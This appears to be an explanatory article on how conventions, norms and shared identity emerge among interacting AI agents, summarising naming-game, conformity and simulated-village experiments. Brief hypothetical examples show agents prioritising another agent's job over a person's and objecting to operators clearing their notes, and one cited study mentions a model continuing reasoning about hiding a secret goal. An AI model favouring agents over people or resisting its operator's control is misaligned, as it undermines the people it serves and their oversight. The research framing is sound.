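# Emergent norms and collective self-narratives among interacting AI agents

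## What norms, shared identity and collective self-narratives mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and often with a memory, so it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. People use agents to write software, answer email and do research. Increasingly, several agents work on one job or post in the same place, and read one another's messages. These agents can settle on shared ways of doing things, correct others that break a rule, and write about themselves as "we". Researchers have looked for such behaviour in laboratory games, in simulated towns, on Moltbook (a forum for agents that opened in January 2026), and on a message board that OpenAI's agents built for themselves in July 2026.

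The terms "norm", "identity" and "story" come from the study of people. Used loosely, they make almost any exchange between agents look like a society. Philosophers and psychologists defined them more strictly, and most of their definitions apply to agents without a clause or two about feeling and mutual knowledge.

### How one agent's message changes what another does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and produces a likely continuation. When the weights are fixed, what the model writes differs from one occasion to the next only because of the context and some randomness in the choice of words.

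The rest of an agent is ordinary software around the model. A well-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run an agent on their own computer and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent has a folder with separate plain text files for its operating instructions, its persona and tone, and information about its user. At the start of a session, the program copies these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context. The model can then call tools, for instance to edit a file or run a command. The program adds the result of each call to the context and runs the model again. It also runs the model on a schedule, by default about every 30 minutes, without a message from anyone. These scheduled runs are called heartbeats in OpenClaw, and the agent may use them to check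 email or social media mentions.

Nothing in the model itself carries over from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the instruction template that comes with the program, includes the line "These files are your continuity." It has the agent keep dated notes, distil them from time to time into a long-term memory file, and update its own instructions when it learns a lesson.

Suppose agent A posts on a forum, "Put a one-line summary above any long answer." A heartbeat later starts agent B, which reads the forum. A's post is now in B's context alongside B's own instructions, and it shifts the probabilities of what B writes next. B may put a summary above its next answer. If B also makes a note about summaries, that note can return to its context the next day, when A's post is no longer there. Agent C, which reads only B's answers, can pick up the habit without having seen A's post.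 No agent has been retrained, so deleting the posts and notes would return all three to their original behavior.

Norms do not always pass from one agent or session to the next. Developers train models to give an operator's instructions more weight than a web page, though both arrive as text in the same context. OpenClaw truncates files that grow too long, and its template keeps the long-term memory file out of group chats to protect the owner's privacy. A habit that no agent writes down can be lost by the next session. But one agent can also shape another from its first day. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, introduces an agent called Flux that was set up through conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of by a person as usual.

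### Conventions

The standard account of convention is the philosopher David Lewis's, from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. Lewis started from coordination problems. Two people want to have dinner together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same place and 0 if they do not. Both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone, and so is both going to Fabio's. Nothing in the payoffs favours either one. A convention is a solution to such a problem that keeps itself going. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a group acts in some recurring situation is a convention when:

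1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. the members have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. each prefers that all conform, so long as at least all but one do;
5. each would have the same preference for some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, if the group were following that one.

The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

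Two agents that share a task list might start with different labels for finished items, one writing DONE and the other CLOSED. If the second agent switches to DONE to match the first, and agents that join later write DONE because the list is full of it, the group has a convention, even though CLOSED would have worked just as well.

It is hard to say what would show that language models have common knowledge of anything, but whether convention requires common knowledge is disputed even for people. Tyler Burge pointed out that an isolated society might believe its language to be the only possible one, and its language would still be conventional. Ruth Millikan dropped the requirement of rationality altogether and defined a convention as a pattern that a population reproduces largely because of precedent, so that if the earlier instances had been different, the later ones would have differed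 to match. Millikan's definition suits AI agents because researchers can test for such a pattern by changing the precedents. A convention among agents, then, is a regular way of doing something that each agent follows because the others do, where another way would have worked as well.

### Norms

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sorts collective behaviour by people's reasons for it. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do, which she calls a custom. A woman who wears very high heels because the fashionable crowd wears them is following a descriptive norm. Her choice depends on what she expects others to do, but nobody will reprimand her for wearing flat shoes. Someone who pushes into a queue does get reprimanded, because they have broken a social norm. People prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that most of their reference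 network follows it (an empirical expectation) and that most of the network thinks they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Their reference network is the people whose conduct and opinion matter to them in that choice.

Very little of this requires an inner life. Bicchieri uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, which can differ from liking. For example, a person who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. To test an agent's expectations, a researcher can ask it to predict what the others will do or object to, or can alter what it has read about them and see whether its behavior changes.

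Suppose an agent posts a transcript that contains its user's home address. Another agent replies, "Please take that down. We don't post our users' details here." The first answers, "Removed. I saw others doing it last week and assumed nobody minded." That answer shows both expectations, about what other agents do and about what they will accept. The second agent's message is norm enforcement, a reply or action that corrects, warns or penalises another agent for breaking a norm.

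However, the rebuke alone is weak evidence of a norm. Developers train models to protect personal data, and a model with that training may object to the address whatever other agents do or think. Bicchieri considers a rule that people follow regardless of others closer to a moral conviction than to a social norm. An agent that stops objecting once it reads that the rest of the forum sees no harm would be evidence of a norm. Asking agents whether they approve of the rule is a poor substitute for observing such a change. Bicchieri notes that people's general attitudes correlate weakly, if at all, with their behaviour.

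A convention can turn into a norm. Lewis thought this usually happens, because members of a group come to see that others expect and want them to conform and will think badly of them if they don't. Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could keep a convention going forever without anyone enforcing it. Among AI agents, conventions and norms need separate evidence.

### Shared identity

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, define a group as people who see themselves as members of the same social category, have some emotional involvement in that membership, and agree to some degree on how to value the group. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from such categories. The theory grew out of experiments that sorted people into groups on a trivial pretext and had them award money to other participants, each identified only by a code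 number and a group label. The participants favoured their own group, and cared more about beating the other group than about getting the most money for their own. The category alone was enough to produce this bias, since the groups had no earlier hostility or conflict of interests and the participants did not interact during the experiment.

For agents, the definition must drop its emotional clause, since nobody knows how to check it. The remaining criteria are that agents class themselves with other agents as one group and treat members differently from outsiders. For example, an agent that runs a shared computer might write, "Two jobs are waiting, one from an agent and one from a person. I'm running the agent's first. We look after our own." Another agent might reply, "I'd do the same for you."

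The order of the jobs is much stronger evidence there than the "we", because language models use that pronoun freely. When Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Critics of the original experiments suspected that participants favoured their group because they thought the experimenters expected it. Tajfel and Turner replied that few participants guessed the hypothesis when questioned afterwards. This objection is harder to answer for a language model, because merely mentioning two groups in a prompt may lead it to draw on text in which groups compete.

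### Collective self-narratives and stances on treatment

A group may also have a story about itself. The philosopher David Carr (2019), in *Narrative and the Real World*, holds that storytelling is a social activity and that a practical narrative process constitutes a community much as it constitutes a person. A collective self-narrative among agents is an account of who they are as a group, where they come from and how others treat them, which many of them repeat and build on. For example, one agent might write, "We all learned from the same books, and then someone started us up separately," and a second might add, "And every morning we read our own notes to find out who we were." If a third calls this "the first reading", agents that never saw the exchange might use the phrase a week later as if everyone knew it. The narrative is collective because other agents take it up, which would not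 happen if each agent posted its own origin story and ignored the others'.

Such accounts often touch on treatment. A stance on treatment is a position an agent states about how people or other systems use, reward, restrict or replace it. WordDisk's *Stance (linguistics)* explains that linguists use "stance" for a public act in which speakers position themselves towards something. The term is useful here because the act can be observed without knowing what lies behind it. For example, one agent might write, "My operator clears my notes every Friday. Someone should ask us first." Another might reply, "Mine does too. They're the operator's notes and I see no harm in it." Both have taken a stance, but neither message settles whether anything can be good or bad for an agent, or whether agents have subjective experience.

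Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish a language model from the character whose words it produces. They think it is sensible to discuss the character's beliefs and goals, as readers do with people in a novel, but riskier to ascribe them to the model. "The agent objects" can accurately describe the character's words and actions whichever view of the model is correct.

### What "emergent" requires

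The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* focuses on norms that arise from individuals' interactions without planning or design. By this definition, an emergent norm must depend on the interaction, so that it would be missing or different if the agents had never read one another's messages. It must also be something nobody put in the agents' training, instructions or files beforehand. Bicchieri uses "emergent" more loosely, applying it even to customs, in which each person acts independently. Her usage would cover many people opening umbrellas in the rain, and almost anything that many copies of one model do.

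Interaction can also strengthen a tendency that agents already have. If each agent alone leans slightly towards DONE and the group ends up unanimous, only the unanimity is emergent, because the lean was built into the agents.

### Five rival explanations

Suppose that over a month, most agents on the forum used by the agents whose notes disappear on Fridays come to hold the first view, write of deletion as something done to "us", and rebuke any agent that defends it. Their posts would look like evidence of a norm, a shared identity and a stance on how they are treated, but at least five other things could have produced them, alone or together.

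The agents may be imitating text their models were trained on. Marks and colleagues argue that a language model first learns to simulate the characters in its training text, including forum users and fictional AIs, and that later training refines one character, the assistant. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued with making paperclips, the stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that its later training had encouraged that goal. Science fiction also has many machines that plead not to be erased, so a model continuing a page on which AIs discuss deletion could produce similar pleas without any influence from other agents. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. It also does little to explain why one group of copies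 would settle on DONE and another on CLOSED.

The agents may instead have agreed before they met. Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if they could not arrange it in advance, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. They had a shared prior, a preference each of them held before any contact. Copies of one model have far more in common than Schelling's respondents did. If each agent objects to deletion when asked alone, before reading any posts, then the month of discussion did not create the agreement.

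The operators' files are a third source. OpenClaw's template calls the agent's folder "home", its first-run file a "birth certificate" and its owner "your human". An agent that starts from the template has those words in its context when a conversation turns to memory, along with the line about files and continuity. The template also includes etiquette for group chats, such as staying silent when someone has already answered. An observer who saw agents behaving tactfully on a forum might credit them with a norm that the program's developers wrote. Each operator can also add a persona that is proud, aggrieved or devout.

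A person may have written the posts. An operator can dictate a message word for word, order the agent to argue a position, or, on a site that does not check who is posting, use the agent's account without involving a model. This differs from giving the agent a persona file, which still leaves the agent to compose the text. Readers can seldom tell from the text alone that a person wrote it.

Finally, each agent may have its own reason to object. An agent without notes repeats work and fails at tasks, so any agent with a long job has grounds to defend its files, whatever the others say. This is the umbrella case, a custom in Bicchieri's sense, which many agents can follow without influencing one another. But a custom can become a norm. Agents that first objected to protect their own work may come to expect objections from the others and to rebuke those that keep quiet. The group's expectations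 would then sustain a practice that began because the agents shared a task.

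## Controlled experiments on how conventions form and change

In a laboratory, researchers can easily rule out most rival explanations for agreement among agents. They write every instruction, no outsider can post in an agent's place, and they can ask a model the question alone before it reads anything from another agent. Researchers usually give agents a choice between equally good options, such as two letters of the alphabet, and check whether the agents end up choosing the same one.

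### The naming game

The best-known design is the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population comes to share words. Players meet in random pairs and try to pick the same name from a pool, and both earn a reward if they match. Players remember only a few past games and never see the whole population, so none of them is trying to bring about general agreement.

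Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, describe a minimal version that needs no rewards. Each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at first. In each encounter one agent speaks and another listens. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete every other word they have. If not, the listener adds it. Here is a possible run with four agents:

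| Encounter | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents Q and says it to B | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | C invents M and says it to D | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | A says Q to C, which adds it | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | C says Q to D, which adds it | Q | Q | M, Q | M, Q |
| 5 | B says Q to D, a match | Q | Q | M, Q | Q |
| 6 | D says Q to C, a match | Q | Q | Q | Q |

After six encounters everyone uses Q, and M cannot come back because only an agent with an empty list invents words. In the fourth encounter, C was equally likely to say Q or M. If C had said M, D would have recognised it, both would have gone back to M alone, and the group would have been evenly split again. Over many runs, Q and M would win about equally often.

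If agents with both words on their lists say one of them slightly more often, that word wins every time in a large enough population. So the minimal game can turn a small individual preference into a unanimous collective one, but it cannot produce a collective preference when individual agents have none.

### Language models in the game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game with rewards. They tested Llama 2 70B Chat, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually in populations of 24 copies of one model. In each game, two agents simultaneously chose from a pool of ten letters, shown to each agent in a new random order. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

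The prompt listed the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The stated aim was to maximise one's own points given the other player's behaviour. The prompt didn't mention a population or how the program chose partners. It described the model as an observer who had to predict a player's next move, and the prediction counted as the move.

Most early games failed. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. Three of the four models had a shared convention by round 15, with the average agent playing once or twice per round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and populations choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement. Once a population had settled on a letter, it usually kept that letter indefinitely.

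### How unbiased agents can produce a biased group

With ten equally good letters, each should win about a tenth of the time. In the experiment, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The lists were in random order, so a preference for whichever letter came first can't explain the result.

A shared prior partly explains why populations favour particular letters. When the pool was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, before they had any history, and the population converged on A. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore tested for a prior in the ten-letter pool, which had no A, by recording what agents chose with an empty memory. Both Llama 3 models showed a statistically significant preference, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Yet populations of all four models favoured particular letters, including some that agents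 had been less likely to pick at the start.

To find out why, they cut the pool to two letters, Q and M. They collected 10,000 opening moves from each model (5,000 from Llama 3), and no model significantly preferred either letter. Populations of every model still settled on one letter more often than the other. The researchers call the favoured letter the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

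Llama 3.1 shows how this happens. Agents chose M on their first move 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. In the second game, an agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible histories, agents chose M 48.7% of the time, also consistent with chance. A preference for M appeared in the third game. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. From then on, agents met M more often and matched on it more often, so they played it more.

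The collective bias came from how the model reacts to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect. In principle, a researcher can find it without a group, by giving a single model made-up histories. Flint and colleagues, the same research group with one addition, did this in their follow-up. With two words and a memory of five games, there are 1,365 possible memories. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated populations by drawing from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched games between the actual models. "Collective bias" is a fair name for a preference that only shows up through interaction, if it doesn't imply that the group has a preference its members' dispositions don't explain.

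The first-move test could easily have missed a true lean of one percentage point, which can pass for chance in 10,000 draws. Groups could then have magnified that lean, but this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because some groups in the follow-up went against their members' initial preference. Flint and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words that earlier research had linked to social bias. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight" when alone, but groups of six or more converged on "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical leanings, yet QwQ and Phi-4 groups ended on "her" and the other two on "his".

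Group size mattered too. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. In a small group, a lucky run of early matches can carry either word to victory. In a large one the luck averages out. The mathematics for a very large population is an equation for x_k, the share of agents whose memory is in state k:

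dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing an agent with memory j. The first term describes agents leaving state k by playing another game, and the second describes agents arriving in it from every possible pairing. The equation has no random term, so the starting point determines the outcome. The population size at which the equation becomes a good description ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations never agreed.

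The published version (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) adds a variant in which agents can send a short justification with their choice, and the effects of group size persisted. The paper uses "misalignment" in its title to mean a gap between individual and collective preferences, which need not involve a conflict with human values.

### Committed minorities and tipping points

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. They started populations in complete agreement, with every agent's memory full of the same letter, and introduced agents that always played the other one. The other agents all switched if this committed minority was large enough, but the population stayed mixed if it was too small. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group.

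The size of the committed group needed to overturn a convention varied across language models and conventions. In Llama 3 populations, a committed group of 2%, or one agent out of 48, could overturn the weak convention. Overturning the strong convention in Llama 2 populations took a committed majority of 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's thresholds fell between these extremes. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weak convention abandoned it without any committed agents.

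These percentages are hard to compare. Llama 3 agents had a memory of three games instead of five, and for the other models the threshold was the smallest group that succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them. A later experiment with newer models also found that the outcome depends on the model and on which option it already favours.

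### Following the majority without a reward

In the naming game, agents earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed this incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026 and led to news reports about 1,000 agents agreeing without anyone telling them to.

The experiment covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, again in groups of copies of the same model. Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents under random names with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent saw neither its own previous choice nor any earlier round. The program randomly swapped the options' names throughout to cancel out any preference for a particular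 letter.

Let m be the size of the majority, from −1 (everyone supports the second option) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (everyone supports the first). For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so that m is 0.2. With β = 0, the next agent is equally likely to pick either option. With β = 1, it picks the first option about 60% of the time, so the majority stays the same size. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. β = 1 is therefore the threshold above which majorities grow and below which they fade. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom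 tends to line up with the rest.

Full agreement requires a stronger pull, because an agent facing a unanimous group still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number who do so drops below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Below this threshold, the time needed for everyone to agree grows exponentially with group size, so in practice full agreement never happens.

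For most models β also fell as the list of other agents got longer, which sets a limit on group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated where each model's β meets the threshold:

| Model | Group size at which agreement fails | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested | above 3.5 |

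The weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached agreement in 20 runs with 50 agents. In general, models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test could agree in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with primates, whose groups tend to be larger in species with a larger neocortex, and with the roughly 200 relationships a person is said to be able to maintain. The comparison is weak because people in a group that size know one another, while these agents read a list of random names and never met the same "friend" twice. De Marzo more cautiously told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the result is a basic ingredient of cooperation but doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

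Researchers also disagree about what causes the size limit. De Marzo and colleagues attribute it to the social side of the task, because the models counted about equally well however long the list was. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) instead attributes it to perception, arguing that models get worse at judging proportions as the list gets longer. Both could be right about their own tests, since a model that counts correctly when asked to count may not do so when asked for an opinion. If perception is the cause, agents given totals such as "612 for, 388 against" should have no such limit, and the figures in the table reflect how old models read lists more than how they form groups.

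### Wrong answers and contested opinions

The same group then studied choices where the options differ. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after actors gave an obviously wrong answer. According to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), models that did very well on a simple visual test when tested alone began to give wrong answers confidently under group pressure.

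How sure a model was beforehand matters, because following others can be sensible on a question it finds difficult but is much less so when it already knows the answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a design that can separate these cases. A model fills the blank in a sentence many times alone and many times after reading other participants' answers, and the researchers vary how plausible the model initially found the others' word. They note that terms such as "influence" label the conditions and do not imply that a model feels pressure.

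For opinions, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the majority-following experiment on nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, with 100 pairs of opposing positions. Most were political, such as gun rights against gun control. They added a term h to the formula for the model's own preference:

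P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The agent is undecided when m = −h, so h is the size of the opposing majority that cancels its preference. If β is large enough and h is small enough, a group can get stuck on the side its members don't prefer. For β = 2, this can happen when h is below about 0.27, a preference that a 63 to 37 majority would cancel.

Groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B behaved as the formula predicts. Given a choice between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 45 did, virtually all runs ended on biological sex classification. Given a choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group chose renewables regardless of how it started. The formula predicts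 that a Gemma 3 27B group can get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs of options, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Changes caused by committed agents could also last after those agents left. Adding 35 of them to a group of 50 Gemma agents reversed the group's position on gender classification, and the group did not revert once they were gone. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents made no lasting difference, while in some other cases a committed share below 10% was enough. Agents had no memory between turns and saw only a list of the group's choices, so after the committed agents left, their influence remained only in the choices of the agents they had converted.

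De Marzo and colleagues' experiment shows that a list of other agents' answers can outweigh a model's own preference on a contested question. It does not test whether a group would give up something its developers had trained it firmly to refuse, so press reports that the agents adopted "unsafe values" go beyond the evidence. The researchers call a group misaligned if it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen starting from an even split, so a group that prefers dogs but gets stuck on cats, one of the pairs tested, counts as misaligned. The agents also answered with only a label, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it.

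### Communities that exchange reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents running the same small model, over eight rounds. Agents voted on either competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements to agree or disagree with. Each agent had a persona, which was a short profile of a person for politics and the worked solution to another problem for mathematics. In each round, an agent voted and sent its connections a short message with one reason for its choice. Messages from friendly and unfriendly connections arrived in separate inboxes.

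El and colleagues asked for every vote five times and averaged the results, so an agent's opinion could range from −1 to +1. They describe a community by its average opinion and its conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. A community is polarized if, for example, half the agents are at +1 and half at −1, which gives an average of 0 and a conviction of 1. It is indifferent if all the agents waver around 0, so that both numbers are close to 0. In consensus, the average is high in either direction and so is conviction. Most communities started indifferent, and conviction rose for every model on both kinds of question. The boundaries between the three regimes are somewhat arbitrary, since El and colleagues set them so that each regime would contain the same number of observations. Movement between regimes over time is therefore better evidence than the share of observations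 in each.

To predict these changes, they extended the majority-following rule to a network:

P(agent i votes +1) = σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The s_j are the votes of the agent's connections, and J_ij is +1 for a friendly connection, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if the two don't communicate. The term g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question. "Social pressure" here rises when an agent disagrees with its friends or agrees with its opponents, and the model assumes that agents tend to reduce it.

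With a single β, the rule assumed that agents move away from opponents as strongly as they move towards friends, and for some models it did little better than chance. El and colleagues then estimated the two effects separately and found that the assumption was wrong. A friendly connection had a weight between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and type of question. An unfriendly one usually had a small positive weight, so agents moved slightly towards their opponents. Only GPT-4o mini, on political questions, clearly moved away. Two opposed camps are hard to sustain with so little repulsion, which helps explain why communities drifted towards consensus.

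The improved rule did well on questions it had not been fitted to. On a scale where predicting no vote changes scores 50, it scored 75 to 86 when predicting the next round and 61 to 77 when predicting all later votes from only the opening ones. It did about as well on a mixed community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the approach isn't limited to small or old models. Single communities remained hard to predict. Reruns with the same personas, question and network often ended differently, and the rule was better at estimating how many communities would reach each outcome than at predicting the outcome of a particular one.

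Discussion improved the answers to mathematics problems on average, and majorities switched from wrong to correct answers more often than the reverse. The fitted weights suggest that agents with the correct answer had more influence on their friends. El and colleagues call this truth-seeking, but their rule leaves out the content of the messages, so it can't show whether better arguments caused the effect. They also note that models often do better with more computation, which eight rounds of reading and answering provide. On political statements, three of the four small models drifted to the right as they talked. El and colleagues suggest that interaction amplified a bias in the underlying models.

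### Limits of these experiments

In the naming game, agents earn points for choosing the same name, and their prompt instructs them to collect points. The game shows that they can find a shared name, but not whether they would look for one without the instruction. The majority-following studies avoid this problem, but their prompt contains little besides a list of other agents' choices, and a language model given thirty k's and twenty z's may simply continue the pattern. The result is hardly a convention by Lewis's definition, since no agent gains anything by matching. It better fits Millikan's definition, which requires only precedent.

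Nearly all these populations were also copies of a single model, so their agents respond to the same history with the same probabilities. That makes agreement easier than it might be on a forum where different models meet. The mixed community in *Physics of Agents* is an exception, but its agents were answering questions and didn't need to settle on a shared practice. Most designs also let any agent meet any other, or show each agent the whole group. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) restricted agents to their neighbours in a network and found that groups could get stuck, with most agents agreeing with their neighbours but no agreement across the group. Letting agents message a neighbour privately made general agreement even less likely. Agents that each read a small part of a large forum might therefore end up with several local conventions.

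Finally, none of this is yet evidence of a norm. In the basic naming game, an agent can only send its partner a name, so it has no way to object. The 50-point loss doesn't work as a rebuke either, because the agent that kept to the convention loses as much as the one that broke it. If a committed agent played the wrong letter for 30 rounds, the others could only keep their own letter or switch.

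## Simulated societies and unscripted conversations between models

Agents in a naming game discuss only a letter. In a simulated society, a designer gives agents names, jobs, neighbours and homes, and they can invite, persuade and scold one another in ordinary language. This leaves much more room for norms to appear, but it also means that the designer's choices determine a large part of what the agents later do.

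### A village of written characters

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a village in a simple video game, and filled it with 25 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships, and their software stored each clause in that agent's memory.

Each agent kept a record of what it saw and did, in plain sentences. Before a decision, the software scored all of the agent's memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, and put the highest-scoring ones in the model's context. The model rated importance from 1, for brushing one's teeth, to 10, for a break-up. When the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software prompted the model to draw general conclusions, such as that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research. These "reflections"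 also went into memory and shaped later plans.

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news among the agents, that Sam was running for mayor and that Isabella wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, they asked every agent about both and searched its memory for the conversation where it had heard the news. Eight agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party, counting Sam and Isabella themselves. Five of the 12 besides Isabella who knew about the party came. Over the two days, the number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300.

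News of the party spread and agents met at a set time, but a single party is neither a convention nor a norm. Smallville did have rules of conduct, but agents sometimes broke them. The college dorm had a bathroom for one person, and some agents walked in on others, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. Others entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest relabelling the room a "one-person bathroom", which would fix the problem by including the norm in the description of the environment.

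### Software that spreads norms

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, used the same village to study norms directly. They put ten agents in and around a café, and gave them software for acquiring rules:

1. Three agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", start with personal rules that the model derives from their character descriptions. All three descriptions favour not smoking indoors and being quiet in public. Two of the three favour tipping.
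2. When an agent sees another break one of its rules, the software has it decide, in character, whether to speak up. Ren and colleagues expected entrepreneurs always to do so.
3. After a conversation, the software asks the listener to pick out any rule it contained and rate the rule's importance.
4. The rule joins the listener's own list if it passes four checks, one of which is that it doesn't contradict a rule already there.
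5. The software shows the agent its list whenever it plans or acts, though the agent may still ignore a rule.

Ren and colleagues measured how far a norm had spread by both the share of agents with the rule on their list and the share whose plans and actions followed it. In all five runs, every agent had adopted and obeyed the rules on smoking and noise by the end of the second day. Tipping took longer but also became the norm in every run, although the agents had started out evenly split on it.

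One character, Carlos, began as a habitual indoor smoker. When an ordinary agent complained, he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lit another, and an entrepreneur told him that the café prohibited smoking. The rule then went onto his list. The next day he followed it and enforced it himself by reminding another agent who was breaking it.

But the design has every agent watch for violations and extract rules from what others say, so enforcement was close to guaranteed. The smoking rule is also common in a language model's training text. A better test would have the entrepreneurs campaign *for* smoking indoors. If the café took up smoking, the campaign would clearly have mattered, and if it banned smoking anyway, the norm probably came from the model. Tipping is the closest to such a test because opinion was split, but the entrepreneurs leaned the same way in all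 five runs.

Some rules appeared that nobody had supplied, such as "maintain a healthy environment" and a proposal to smoke only in designated areas. These are better candidates for norms the agents created themselves. But the software periodically prompts agents to merge specific rules into more abstract ones, and merging several rules about smoke would likely produce one about a healthy environment.

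### Bigger worlds and later generations

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) ran populations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the building game Minecraft. Altera reports that agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. It measured them against "civilizational benchmarks" drawn from human history, so the researchers had decided beforehand which achievements to look for. The spread of religion also doesn't show that agents invented it, because a belief can spread through a large population after a designer gives it to a few agents, much as news of Isabella's party spread.

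*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) uses a game about giving instead of a simulated village. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one agent in a pair is the donor, and the other receives double whatever the donor gives up. If a donor gives 5, it has 5 left and the recipient has 20, so the pair is richer but the donor is poorer. Everyone does well in a group of generous agents, but a miser in that group does even better. Donors see information about the recipient's reputation, so they could enforce a norm of generosity by giving less to misers.

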